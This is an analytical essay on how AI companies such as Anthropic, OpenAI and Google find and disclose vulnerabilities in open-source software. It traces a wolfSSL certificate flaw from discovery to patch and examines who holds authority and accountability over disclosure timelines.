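# Private AI Vulnerability Finders and the Security of Open-Source Software: Who Decides and Who Answers for It

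## How flaws in open-source software are found, reported and fixed

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy, change and build into products. Browsers, phones, bank servers and hospital equipment all contain it, because a company that needs to compress a file or encrypt a connection seldom writes the code itself when a good free version exists. All code contains mistakes, and some of them are vulnerabilities, which an attacker can use to do something the software should prevent. Whoever discovers a vulnerability is its finder. For decades, finders were mostly independent researchers, security firms, intelligence agencies and criminals. More recently, a few AI companies, above all Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also become finders by using AI models to search widely used open-source projects. Anthropic alone had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects by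 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

Copying open-source code does not use it up, but the work of maintaining it does run short, so the frequent comparison to a commons holds only in part. Maintainers decide what goes into a project and release its fixes. Many are unpaid, and a project with millions of users may have one or two. When the Heartbleed vulnerability was disclosed in 2014 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypted much of the web's traffic, the project had a single full-time developer. Firms that build on such a library save the cost of writing it, and each has little reason to pay for its upkeep while someone else does it. Every new vulnerability report takes up some of the maintainers' limited time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's search for flaws in important software, reports that several maintainers had described themselves as "severely capacity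 constrained" and that some had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

### One vulnerability, from discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an encryption library for small devices such as sensors and routers, and Anthropic puts the number of devices that use it in the billions. A company of the same name maintains it and sells licences for it, so wolfSSL has more staff to call on than a volunteer project, and its speed in what follows is no guide to the rest of open source.

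The vulnerability was in how wolfSSL checked certificates. When a phone connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a file in which a trusted organisation (a certificate authority) confirms by digital signature that the server's key belongs to the bank. Software on the phone has to check that signature. Before version 5.9.1, wolfSSL did not check that the digest, a short fingerprint of the certificate's contents, was long enough, or that the type of signature matched the type of key. An attacker could therefore forge certificates and, in Anthropic's example, run a fake banking site that looked genuine to visitors.

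Anthropic's model Claude found the flaw on 26 March 2026, according to the company's public entry for it, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*. At this stage the finder alone decides which project to search, how long to search it and which results to examine first. The finder needs no permission, because an open-source licence lets anyone read the code.

A finding then needs triage, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and how urgently it needs a fix. Anthropic pays outside security firms to triage part of what its models find, but its own staff triaged this finding. The maintainer repeats these checks when the report arrives, and a false report can take as many hours as a true one.

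Anthropic sent wolfSSL a private report, with a suggested fix, on the day of the discovery, and wolfSSL acknowledged it the same day. A private report starts the disclosure window, the number of days before the finder publishes the details. The software industry's convention, which Anthropic follows, is 90 days, or around 45 days after a fix is released if the fix comes sooner. The finder sets the window, and a maintainer can ask for more time but cannot force the finder to give it.

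The maintainer decides what the fix looks like and when it goes out. wolfSSL says it repaired this flaw in one day, but users waited until 8 April, thirteen days after the report, for the company to release version 5.9.1. That is close to the two-week average that Anthropic reported in May for the serious flaws its strongest model had found. The release fixed 22 vulnerabilities by wolfSSL's count, and the company noted the "many quality AI-assisted vulnerability reports" it had received. Its credits name Anthropic, or the security firm Calif working with Anthropic's model, for nine of the 22. A release can also help attackers, because the old and new code are both public and anyone who compares them can see which checks the maintainer added and work backwards to the attack.

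The next step is the CVE record, an entry in the shared public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability one identifier. wolfSSL is one of the organisations authorised to assign identifiers for their own products. It reserved CVE-2026-5194 on 30 March and published the record on 9 April, according to the copy in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database. The record credits the discovery to Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, whereas Anthropic's own entry credits Claude.

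The maintainer also decides which fixes get a CVE record. In *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*, a notice to a public security mailing list, Solar Designer (2026) pointed out that many changes in the release without a CVE record might also matter for security. A user who reads only the CVE catalogue would miss them.

A CVE record usually carries a severity rating, which grades the harm a vulnerability could do as low, medium, high or critical. wolfSSL scored this vulnerability 9.3 out of 10 and the US government's vulnerability database scored it 9.1, both of which count as critical. Severity ratings do not predict whether a vulnerability will be attacked. In April the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of this one, and in October a statistical model put the chance of attacks in the coming month at about 0.3 per cent, lower than for four in five catalogued vulnerabilities.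 Anthropic notes that maintainers rate flaws by their own projects' rules, so one may call a flaw critical and another may call it low.

Anthropic, as the finder, chose when to publish its full analysis. It did so on 2 June, 68 days after the report and 55 days after the fix.

A fix protects users only once it is installed. The time between a fix's release and its installation is called the patch gap, and it depends on people whom neither the finder nor the maintainer controls. Makers of devices that contain wolfSSL have to issue their own updates, which the owners then have to install. Even after wolfSSL had released the fix, Debian's *CVE-2026-5194* listed the library as vulnerable in three released versions of the Debian operating system, with the comment "Minor issue". Debian's maintainers did not explain why they rated the flaw so much lower than wolfSSL did, but a distributor judges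 the danger to its own users and may well find it smaller. Red Hat, another distributor, had nothing to fix. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5194*, the company builds the database program MariaDB with OpenSSL and does not use the wolfSSL code bundled with MariaDB. wolfSSL's *Guidance for FIPS Customers* (2026) warned customers with builds licensed for a US federal cryptography standard that, if their programs called a certain function directly, they might stay exposed even after updating, until they added a check to their own code.

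### Secrecy and rediscovery

While a finder waits for a fix, someone else may find the same vulnerability. This rediscovery happened at least twice in wolfSSL that spring. Claude found a memory error in the library's handling of certificate dates on 26 March, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-6615Y595 · wolfSSL*, and another in its handling of encrypted messages on 2 April, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-JS5D1Z2X · wolfssl/wolfssl*. wolfSSL fixed both on 8 April and credited both to researchers at the Korea Institute of Energy Technology. Two cases in one library are too few to give a general rate, and several groups were searching wolfSSL at the time, but the cases show that a finder's head start can be short. If the second finder had been a criminal, keeping the vulnerability secret would not have protected users.

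Rediscovery matters to an old dispute over what finders should do with what they know. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, fixed or not, on the view that users can then defend themselves and that public pressure speeds up repairs, but attackers can read the same information. Under no disclosure, the finder tells nobody, perhaps to use or sell the flaw, and users stay exposed to whoever finds it next. Under coordinated disclosure, the compromise that Anthropic and wolfSSL followed, the finder tells the maintainer privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Someone has to decide how much time is enough, and this is normally the finder.

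### Authority without a mandate

wolfSSL, Debian and Red Hat all made decisions about CVE-2026-5194, but they made them in response to a search, a report and a timetable that Anthropic had chosen. An actor in that position has de facto authority: power to make decisions that others must in practice live with, held without a formal grant. No law or election gave it to Anthropic, or to any other private finder.

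The most widely used definition of accountability in political science comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of how to establish whether European institutions answer to anyone. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a group of those concerned. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

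Each part of the definition excludes something that often passes for accountability. Publishing data is not enough, because transparency does not by itself put a specific forum in a position to examine the actor. Consulting people beforehand does not count either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Bovens also argues that an actor who faces no possible consequences is merely supplying information. He requires little formality, since bad publicity can be a consequence and an actor can take on the obligation itself, as with a voluntary audit. By this definition, Anthropic's public entry for the wolfSSL flaw contains information that a forum could use, but it does not show whether any forum exists.

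Bovens had public bodies in mind, but applying his definition to a private company is only a modest stretch, because it depends on the relationship and the actor can be an organisation. He also describes the "problem of many hands", which the wolfSSL case reproduces almost exactly. Suppose that, some weeks after the fix came out, a criminal had used a forged certificate against someone running an unpatched copy of the library. Anthropic chose when to report the flaw, wolfSSL chose when to release the fix, Debian chose whether to hurry, and the user may have ignored an update. A forum looking for the responsible party would find that each of them was part of the explanation.

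Bovens offers three tests for an accountability arrangement: whether it gives citizens and their representatives more control, whether it curbs the abuse of concentrated power, and whether it helps the actor learn from its mistakes. An arrangement can pass one test and fail another. For example, strict control can turn an agency into a rule-obsessed bureaucracy that learns very little.

This leaves open who should sit on the forum. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005) distinguish two answers in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*. In the delegation model, those who hold power answer to whoever entrusted them with it, while in the participation model they answer to the people their decisions affect. The two can conflict sharply. Under the delegation model, the World Bank answers to the governments that created and fund it, but its critics want it to answer to the poor people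 whose lives its loans change.

The delegation model is hard to apply to a private finder because nobody delegated power to it. Under that model, even the phrase "de facto authority" is doubtful, since delegation is what separates authority from raw power. But Grant and Keohane warn against concluding that an actor without delegated powers has nobody to answer to. Many power-holders in world politics, including multinational firms, were never authorised by anyone who could claim to represent the people they affect, and an observer who looks only for delegation will overlook them.

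The participation model fits better, but it is hard to decide who counts as "affected". Grant and Keohane observe that if being affected were enough, everyone who buys petrol would have a seat at OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. The maintainers of wolfSSL are easy to identify, but the devices that contain it have billions of owners, most of whom have never heard of it.

Grant and Keohane list seven accountability mechanisms that already operate in world politics. They differ in who judges misconduct and what the penalty is.

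| Mechanism | Who holds the actor to account | What the actor stands to lose | Rests mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Career prospects | Delegation |
| Supervisory | Another organisation acting as principal, such as a state | Freedom to act, or office | Delegation |
| Fiscal | Funders | Budget | Delegation |
| Legal | Courts | Powers, and in grave cases liberty | Delegation |
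| Market | Investors and consumers | Access to capital, or cheap capital | Participation |
| Peer | Comparable organisations | Standing and support in a network | Participation |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Prestige | Participation |

An actor can be held accountable without having broken any law. In the late 1990s, activists attacked Nike over conditions they considered unfair in its contractors' factories, though the company had not necessarily done anything illegal. Where standards have no legal force, Grant and Keohane expect reputation and peer pressure to be the main ways to hold actors accountable. Many of the rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, including the 90-day window, are customs without legal force.

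All seven mechanisms operate after a decision has been made. Grant and Keohane distinguish them from checks and balances, which stop a decision from taking effect until someone else agrees to it. The difference matters more here than in most fields, because nobody can make a published vulnerability secret again. Judging a finder afterwards can protect users only if the finder expects to be judged and acts more carefully beforehand, and to do that it has to know who will judge it. Who, then, should a private finder answer to, for which of its decisions, and with what consequences?

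## What the AI companies decide, step by step

Across its open-source programme, as in the wolfSSL case, Anthropic makes most decisions itself. It shares some with the security firms it pays and leaves a few to the maintainer.

### What to scan

By May 2026 Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was then withholding from the public because attackers could also have used it. Anthropic said the projects underpin much of the internet and much of its own infrastructure, and promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future. Starting there is sensible, but it makes a library more likely to be scanned if Anthropic uses it. The CVE records that Anthropic lists cover software ranging from the Linux kernel and the web server nginx to the office suite LibreOffice and the social network Mastodon.

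Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company searches closed-source software only with authorisation. The maker of a commercial database can therefore refuse a search, while the maintainers of PostgreSQL, a free database in which Claude has found a serious flaw, cannot.

### How serious each finding is

Claude rates a finding's severity when it first analyses the finding. A security firm may then rate it again, and the maintainer may add a third rating, usually in a published advisory. Anthropic records the three ratings separately, according to *About this dashboard* (2026).

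In May, Anthropic published a check on Claude's judgement. Outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had examined 1,752 of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical in severity. They judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real flaws, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) as high or critical. Claude had therefore overrated the severity of 493 real flaws, nearly a third of the 1,587.

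When Claude overrates a flaw, a reviewer loses some time but can correct the rating. Underrated flaws are harder to catch because Anthropic gives priority to findings rated critical or high, so a dangerous flaw that Claude mistakes for a minor one may wait months for review. The May figures cannot show how often this happens, because they cover only findings that Claude rated as serious. Reviewing a random sample of the findings rated low or medium would give an estimate.

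When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about a flaw's severity, Anthropic promises to generally defer to the maintainer, except on flaws that attackers are already using. The rating will matter more from January 2027, when the company will give maintainers 30 days before publication for critical and high flaws and 45 days for the rest. A maintainer who rates a flaw medium rather than high could therefore gain 15 days.

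### Which findings people check

Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms. A firm triages each finding Anthropic passes on and, if the flaw is real, writes the report for the maintainer. The firms give a second opinion, but Anthropic chose them and decides what they review.

Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November 2026 shows the totals below. A "candidate" is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude has found, before anyone has checked it.

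| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude produced candidates | 37,966 | |
| Outside firms reviewed | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Firms confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Maintainers received after a firm's review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Maintainers received directly from Anthropic | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| Maintainers received in total (680 projects) | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
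| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Maintainers patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

The biggest drop comes at the start, where five out of six candidates have not been reviewed by a firm. The cause is a shortage of reviewers, so we can infer little from the drop about the candidates themselves. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, Anthropic reported over 29,000 candidates, of which it had reviewed about 6,000, and called human validation its bottleneck. Less than four weeks later, the dashboard showed almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews. The October figures cover six months of scanning and the dashboard covers a year, so older findings may account for part of the difference. Even so, the model is clearly producing candidates much faster than the firms can check them.

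The firms have concentrated on findings that looked serious, and nobody has published a comparable check of the others, so the 94.2 per cent does not show that nearly all the unreviewed candidates are real.

### Why confirmed flaws wait

By 2 November, the firms had not passed on to a maintainer 4,147 of the 6,009 findings they had confirmed. They will never pass on some of these, because the confirmed total includes duplicates (real flaws that someone had already reported) and "won't fix" findings (real flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to repair, perhaps because an attacker could hardly ever reach the code). But Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws remain unreported because of limited capacity. In May it had 827 confirmed high or critical flaws waiting, compared with an estimated 530 that it had already reported.

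Time is short for both finders and maintainers. Someone on the finder's side has to check whether a fix already exists and write a report that a busy maintainer can use. Anthropic's policy is to contact a project before sending it a large batch of reports and to try to agree on a pace the project can sustain. A maintainer with fifty serious flaws to fix may well prefer to hear about ten at a time.

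The disclosure window opens only when Anthropic sends the report, which is a problem for users because a confirmed flaw can wait in the company's queue with no deadline. For these flaws, Anthropic's policy sets only the aim of notifying maintainers as soon as possible. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company justified shorter windows by arguing that rediscovery was increasingly likely and that it no longer believed a flaw would stay private for months. The same reasoning applies to flaws that Anthropic has confirmed but not yet reported.

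Anthropic could reply that reporting a flaw sooner to an overloaded maintainer does not get it fixed sooner. That is a good reason to hold back reports to projects already at capacity, but it does not justify delays that occur because the finder lacks people to write the reports. The dashboard's totals do not show how many flaws are waiting for each reason.

### Reports that skip the firms

Almost two-thirds of the reports, 3,225 of 5,087, went directly to maintainers without a firm checking them first. Anthropic's own staff had checked some of these findings, including the wolfSSL certificate flaw. In other cases, the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. The dashboard does not divide the total between these groups, but in May Anthropic said that 1,129 of the bugs it had reported, about 70 per cent of the total at the time, were unvetted. Under the company's policy, a report "generally"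 reflects a finding that a human researcher has confirmed, but at times most of its reports have been unvetted, often at the maintainer's request.

### Why the figures do not form a funnel

The dashboard's figures do not show what share of Claude's discoveries lead to a fix. Dividing 629 patches by 37,966 candidates gives 1.7 per cent, but the later totals combine findings that passed through the firms with findings that did not, so the 5,087 reports are not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed flaws. The patches are not a subset of the acknowledged reports either, because Anthropic counts a fix whether or not the maintainer replied. The company also counts 733 public identifiers, more than the number of patches, because a flaw can receive an identifier before it is fixed and can have both a CVE record and an advisory on GitHub, the site that hosts much open-source code.

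Recent reports also distort the shares. A report sent in late October counts fully in the total on 2 November, although its maintainer has had only days to respond. On 22 May, Anthropic had counted 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6.1 per cent. The share has since doubled to 12.4 per cent, and it would probably keep rising for a while even if Anthropic stopped reporting flaws. It will not reach 100 per cent, because some reports concern flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic also believes that it misses some patches, because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it. A better measure would be the share of one month's reports that had led to a fix after 30, 60 and 90 days.

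Duplicates are another problem. The totals for reports, direct reports and acknowledgements all fell between the October and November updates. Anthropic explained that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of its own other findings, and that it had stopped counting them, along with some it had withdrawn. According to *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026), Anthropic said in October that maintainers had asked for and received nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, but the November dashboard lists only 3,225 direct reports of every kind. If the two figures cover roughly the same reports, maintainers spent time on well over a thousand that should not have been counted.

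Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact than the number of confirmed flaws, though a slow one. When it announced a wider security programme in October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### What happens when nobody answers

By 2 November maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 reports, more than a quarter of the total, though some of these were only days old. When a first report goes unanswered, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, a third party that brokers contact between the finder and the vendor (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). The wait before it does so has been 30 days and will drop to 15 for reports sent from 1 January 2027.

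A coordinator may know the right person to call, but cannot postpone publication. If the maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic's policy is to publish when the disclosure period ends. A volunteer maintainer who is ill or on holiday for a month could come back to find the details of a serious flaw already public.

### What to publish

Until the window closes, the dashboard shows little more than a finding's severity and a cryptographic fingerprint, which outsiders can later compare with the full text. After the window closes, Anthropic reveals the project, the type of flaw and often its own analysis, but it normally withholds the full technical details until users have had time to install the fix.

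Anthropic can also depart from its timetable. It may give a maintainer who is making progress 14 more days, and it reserves the right to adjust deadlines in exceptional circumstances. In November it was holding a number of reports of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that had passed its 90-day deadline, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. The maintainers probably welcomed this, but users of the affected software had no say in the extension and could not have known that it affected them.

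### OSS Scanner

Some projects had asked Anthropic for everything the model had found in their code, reviewed or not (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). In October the company made this a free service, OSS Scanner, which sends projects reports that no human has reviewed.

A project has to opt in. One of its core maintainers submits a file to a public repository with the code's address, a contact and build instructions, and Anthropic checks that the applicant is a core maintainer. Anthropic's strongest models then scan the code without internet access, and AI agents cross-check the findings. The maintainer receives a bundle of reports by email, each explaining a suspected flaw and how to reproduce it and, where possible, proposing a fix. Later scans look for newly introduced flaws and for older ones that earlier scans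 missed. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that how often these scans run depends partly on demand and on how widely the project is used. Anthropic admits that the reports sometimes exaggerate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong. Maintainers can specify how the model should rate severity and which inputs it should treat as hostile, which may help with both problems.

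Anthropic tested an early version by asking professional testers to assess 97 high and critical findings from 48 projects. The testers judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for an ordinary report, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong. Cornelißen objects that the sample left out medium and low findings, which can cause much of the tedious work of triage, and that the testers already checked reports for Anthropic. Maintainers' own experience is therefore valuable evidence. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called AI reports from before Project Glasswing "appalling", but told Anthropic that its reports, including raw ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL counted 74 reports, of which 72 were valid and five led to CVE records. Both projects are well organised. The wolfSSL figures suggest that a report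 can be valid without being important enough for the CVE catalogue.

*OSS Scanner*, Anthropic's guide for maintainers, recommends the service for projects like these that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Nine projects had joined by 10 October, including Bitcoin Core and the package manager Homebrew. Cornelißen complains that this helps those who need it least, while a library that two people maintain in the evenings has to wait for a human reviewer at Anthropic to reach its flaws. The complaint is fair, but opening the service to everyone would not solve the problem, because maintainers with so little time would gain little from more unchecked reports. They would gain more if Anthropic reserved some of its reviewers' time for small projects. OSS Scanner could make this easier by taking large projects out of the review queue.

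An unreviewed report carries no disclosure deadline, though a 90-day window may begin if Anthropic later validates the finding. In November Anthropic excluded unreviewed findings from its shorter windows, and Zorz notes that it did not say which deadline applies to them. Setting a deadline for a report that may be wrong would be unfair, but without one, Cornelißen points out, a real flaw can sit in an inbox without anyone following up. Under the terms of use that Cornelißen describes, maintainers must check every report and proposed fix themselves and keep the reports confidential until they have repaired the flaw, while Anthropic limits its total liability to $1,000 and can end a project's participation at any time. Projects may pause or leave the service, but leaving only returns them to the standard process, in which Anthropic can still scan their code.

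Johnson reports that Anthropic's long-term aim is to automate most triage and patching. OSS Scanner already removes the human check on Anthropic's side, so for now the maintainer has to do it.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (22 September 2025) covers flaws that the company finds in open-source and commercial software, including those found by Aardvark, its AI agent for security research. A security engineer reviews each automated finding before OpenAI first reports it, privately, to the maintainer or vendor. OpenAI usually publishes only after the maintainer or vendor has explicitly agreed, rather than on a fixed date.

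The exceptions are broad, however. OpenAI may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of attacks, if contacting the maintainer seems futile, or if the maintainer has not acted with "appropriate diligence" or seems unlikely to take appropriate action. It may also publish to protect its own rights or property, its users, third parties or the public interest, or when views on severity or patching differ materially. It can also pass information without consent to government agencies and emergency response teams in the United States and abroad. In each case OpenAI judges whether the condition has been met.

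OpenAI's policy has no fixed timelines, so a co-operative maintainer may get far more time than Anthropic would give, but a slow one cannot know when OpenAI will stop waiting and publish. With Anthropic's dates, maintainers and users at least know what to expect, even though the company can move them. OpenAI also reserves the right to change or depart from its policy, and says that the document creates no contract, confers no rights and gives nobody a basis for relying on it. A maintainer who planned a release around OpenAI's practice would have little ground for complaint if the company published early.

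### Google and other finders

Google's AI finder is Big Sleep, an agent built by the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and its team of vulnerability researchers, Project Zero. Much as a human researcher would, a language model reads the source code, identifies a possible mistake, and checks for it by writing small test programs and running the software in a debugger. In a test that Google described in November 2024, the team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite, a database engine found in most phones and browsers, and asked it to look for related mistakes that remained. It found a memory error, which SQLite's developers fixed on the day they heard of it, before the faulty code reached an official release. In August 2025 Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software, and said that a human expert checked the reports before they went out.

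Google also runs OSS-Fuzz, the model for OSS Scanner and the source of its admission criteria. OSS-Fuzz uses fuzzers, which feed software many malformed inputs until something crashes. Under its *Bug disclosure guidelines*, Google makes a reported issue public after 90 days or when a fix is released, whichever comes first. It allows up to 14 more days if a fix already has a release date. Google can attach a deadline to an automated report more easily than Anthropic can, because a fuzzer's report includes an input that has already crashed the program. A language model's report may rest on an argument about what an attacker could do, and the maintainer has to decide whether to believe it.

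Many other organisations now use AI to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale, mostly in their own software. Using Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. These companies maintain the software they search, so they don't set a timetable for anyone else's work.

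### Who makes each decision

| Decision | Who makes it | What binds them | Can an affected party contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which projects to scan | Anthropic | Its own policy, which requires permission only for closed-source software | No, an open-source maintainer cannot refuse a scan |
| First severity rating | Claude | Nothing outside Anthropic | Yes, once the report arrives: Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer |
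| Which findings people review first | Anthropic | Its stated priority for critical and high findings | No, maintainers do not know what is in the queue |
| Whether a finding is real | One of six firms, or Anthropic's staff; in OSS Scanner, AI agents | The firms' arrangements with Anthropic | Yes, the maintainer can reject the report |
| When to report, and how many at once | Anthropic | Its undertaking to seek an agreed pace before sending large batches | Partly: a maintainer can ask for fewer reports or for all of them, but users have no say |
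| When to call in a coordinator | Anthropic | Its own target of 30 days without a reply, or 15 for reports sent from January 2027 | A maintainer can avoid it by replying |
| Whether and how to fix the flaw | The maintainer | The project's own rules, and any contracts with customers | Users can press for a fix or write one, but the maintainer decides whether to accept it |
| When to publish | Anthropic | Its own deadlines, which it can adjust | A maintainer can ask for more time, and Anthropic may refuse |
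| Who may join OSS Scanner | Anthropic, after a maintainer applies | Its published criteria, which it may change | A maintainer can leave at will, and Anthropic can end participation at will |
| When to publish a flaw that OpenAI found | OpenAI, usually with the maintainer's consent | A policy on which nobody may rely | A maintainer can withhold consent, and OpenAI can publish anyway under its exceptions |
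| When to publish a flaw that OSS-Fuzz found | Google | Its own 90-day rule | A maintainer with a scheduled fix can get up to 14 more days |

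## The case for self-imposed rules, and the precedent of Project Zero

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly work under disclosure rules that they wrote themselves, and there is a reasonable argument that they should. A finder can commit itself to a fixed deadline by publishing it, applying it to everyone, including the company that pays its researchers, and recording each exception. Vendors, the companies that make and sell software, then know from the first day when the details of a vulnerability will be published, and a finder that bends the rule to help a partner or hurt a rival has to do so publicly.

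The finder also has a reputation to protect. Engineers at other companies will take its reports less seriously if they stop trusting it, and other researchers will not copy a rule they think unfair. These are the peer and public reputational mechanisms on Grant and Keohane's list. A company can also rewrite its own policy in weeks, while a legislature that had put a 90-day window into law in 2025 might well still be debating whether to amend it.

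Google's Project Zero is a long-running test of this argument. The team has worked to published deadlines for about twelve years and reported more than 2,000 flaws. Some of the world's largest software companies have objected to its rules.

### The launch and the quarrel with Microsoft

Four years before it announced Project Zero, Google decided that users should normally wait no more than 60 days to hear about a critical flaw in their software, though it accepted that vendors could not fix every bug in that time (Google, 2010). When it announced the team in July 2014, Google gave no deadline and promised only to work with vendors to get fixes to users "in a reasonable time" (Evans, 2014). It made firmer pledges that the team would file every flaw in an external database and report it to the vendor and no third party. The team could target any software that large numbers of people depended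 on.

According to Project Zero (2019), the team adopted a 90-day disclosure deadline after its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors decide when the details of flaws came out. Many fixes had taken over six months, and some never arrived. These delays mattered more because the team had growing evidence that attackers were finding many of the same flaws.

On 11 January 2015, Project Zero published details of a flaw in how Windows handles user profiles at login, with sample code. Microsoft planned to release a fix on 13 January, its regular monthly patch day, and had asked Google to wait. The security news site Naked Security (2015) pointed out that Project Zero had done this before, but that this time Google apparently knew a fix was two days away.

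Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) conceded that Google had kept to its announced timetable, but said the decision to publish seemed "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". Its author, Chris Betz, wanted finders to keep the details private until the vendor had released a fix. He argued that attackers exploited almost none of the privately reported flaws before vendors fixed them, and that flaws published before a fix had a far worse record. The post gave no figures, and a vendor can count only the attacks it detects. Betz also wrote that Microsoft would not think it right to search competitors' products for flaws, press for a fix by a certain date and then publish details that attackers could use.

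Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) accused Microsoft of having forced a self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier, when security firms depended on its goodwill and its business. If that is right, Google, a dominant finder of vulnerabilities, took over the rule-making from a dominant vendor rather than from a neutral body.

A month after the Windows publication, Google (2015) announced three changes. A vendor that had scheduled a fix for a specific day within two weeks after the deadline would get a grace period of up to 14 days. Deadlines that fell on a weekend or a US public holiday would move to the next working day. Any flaw still unfixed at its deadline would have a CVE identifier before publication, so that people could refer to it without confusion. Google also extended the 90-day rule from Project Zero to the rest of the company,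 and kept the right to bring deadlines forward or push them back in extreme circumstances.

The security publication Virus Bulletin (2015) was "a bit uncomfortable about Google unilaterally deciding what's best for the Internet" but was glad the company had responded to criticism. Other observers, quoted by TechCentral.ie, had disliked the automatic deadline. One of them, Wisniewski, thought Google wanted it because nobody can call an automatic rule vindictive, as Google's engineers had been called in earlier clashes with Microsoft. Another, Storms, took the grace period as a sign that Google knew a fully automatic process was a mistake.

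The grace period mattered a good deal. Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws to which it could have applied. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 in the next two weeks, and the team published the remaining 60 without a fix. About four in five of the flaws that missed the original deadline were fixed during the grace period. Some vendors may have used the extra two weeks only because they were available, but Microsoft had complained about a real defect in the rule.

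Google also defended the deadline with early results. Vendors had fixed 85 per cent of the first 154 repaired flaws within 90 days, and 95 per cent of the 73 that Project Zero had both reported and seen fixed since October 2014. The second figure is biased in the policy's favour, because a flaw reported after 1 October and fixed by mid-February cannot have taken much more than four months. The longer record is better evidence. By 2019, vendors were fixing 97.7 per cent of the team's reports within the deadline, whereas some fixes had taken more than six months when the team started. One vendor's response time improved by 40 per cent over seven years. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement the deadline caused, because vendors had other reasons to improve and there is no comparison from the same years without a deadline.

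### Five exceptions in twelve years

A self-imposed rule is worth little if the organization that set it waives it whenever a powerful company asks. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports five exceptions in twelve years. They cover ten of the 2,103 entries in the team's records at the time of its last published list.

| Exception | Entries | Normal deadline | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
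| The "task_t" flaw in Apple's operating systems, 2016 | 1 | 90 days | 145 |
| Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors, disclosed in 2018 | 1 | 90 days | 216 |
| A Windows flaw that attackers were using, 2020 | 1 | 7 days | 23 |
| Flaws that attackers were using, found in October 2020 | 3 | 7 days | 98 to 101 |
| Flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems, 2023 | 4 | 90 days | 136 to 174 |

The first exception came out of a negotiation. Slashdot's *Google's 'Project Zero' Hid A Major Vulnerability in Apple's OS and iOS* reports that Google refused Apple's request for a 60-day grace period, then agreed to wait until 21 September. Apple's September fix did not work, and Google kept the flaw private until a later one did. The Register's *How Google's Project Zero made Apple refactor its kernel* (2016) explains that the repair was hard because the flaw lay in the basic design of the kernel,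 the core of the operating system, which had no central point for cutting off access. The Register dates the first report to February, which would make the wait about eight months, rather than the 145 days in Project Zero's list.

Google gave Apple 55 days beyond the deadline in 2016, though it had refused Microsoft two extra days in January 2015. There are decent explanations for the difference, since Apple had to redesign part of its kernel and Google had softened its approach in the meantime. But Google judged both requests itself, and it still decides when to make an exception. Its current policy allows one where publication would probably cause "wild-scale user harm" that a delay would help to prevent. The public record shows how many requests Google granted but not how many it refused, so outsiders cannot check whether similar cases got similar answers.

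### The 2020 and 2021 trials

Until the end of 2019, Project Zero published the details of a flaw after 90 days or when the vendor fixed it, whichever came first. When the team changed the rule, Willis (2020) described two complaints from vendors. They said that publishing soon after a fix exposed users who had not yet installed it. They also found it hard to predict when the team would consider a flaw fixed, especially if they were dealing with more than one of its researchers. The team also worried that vendors in a hurry were "papering over the cracks" and leaving attackers an easy way back in.

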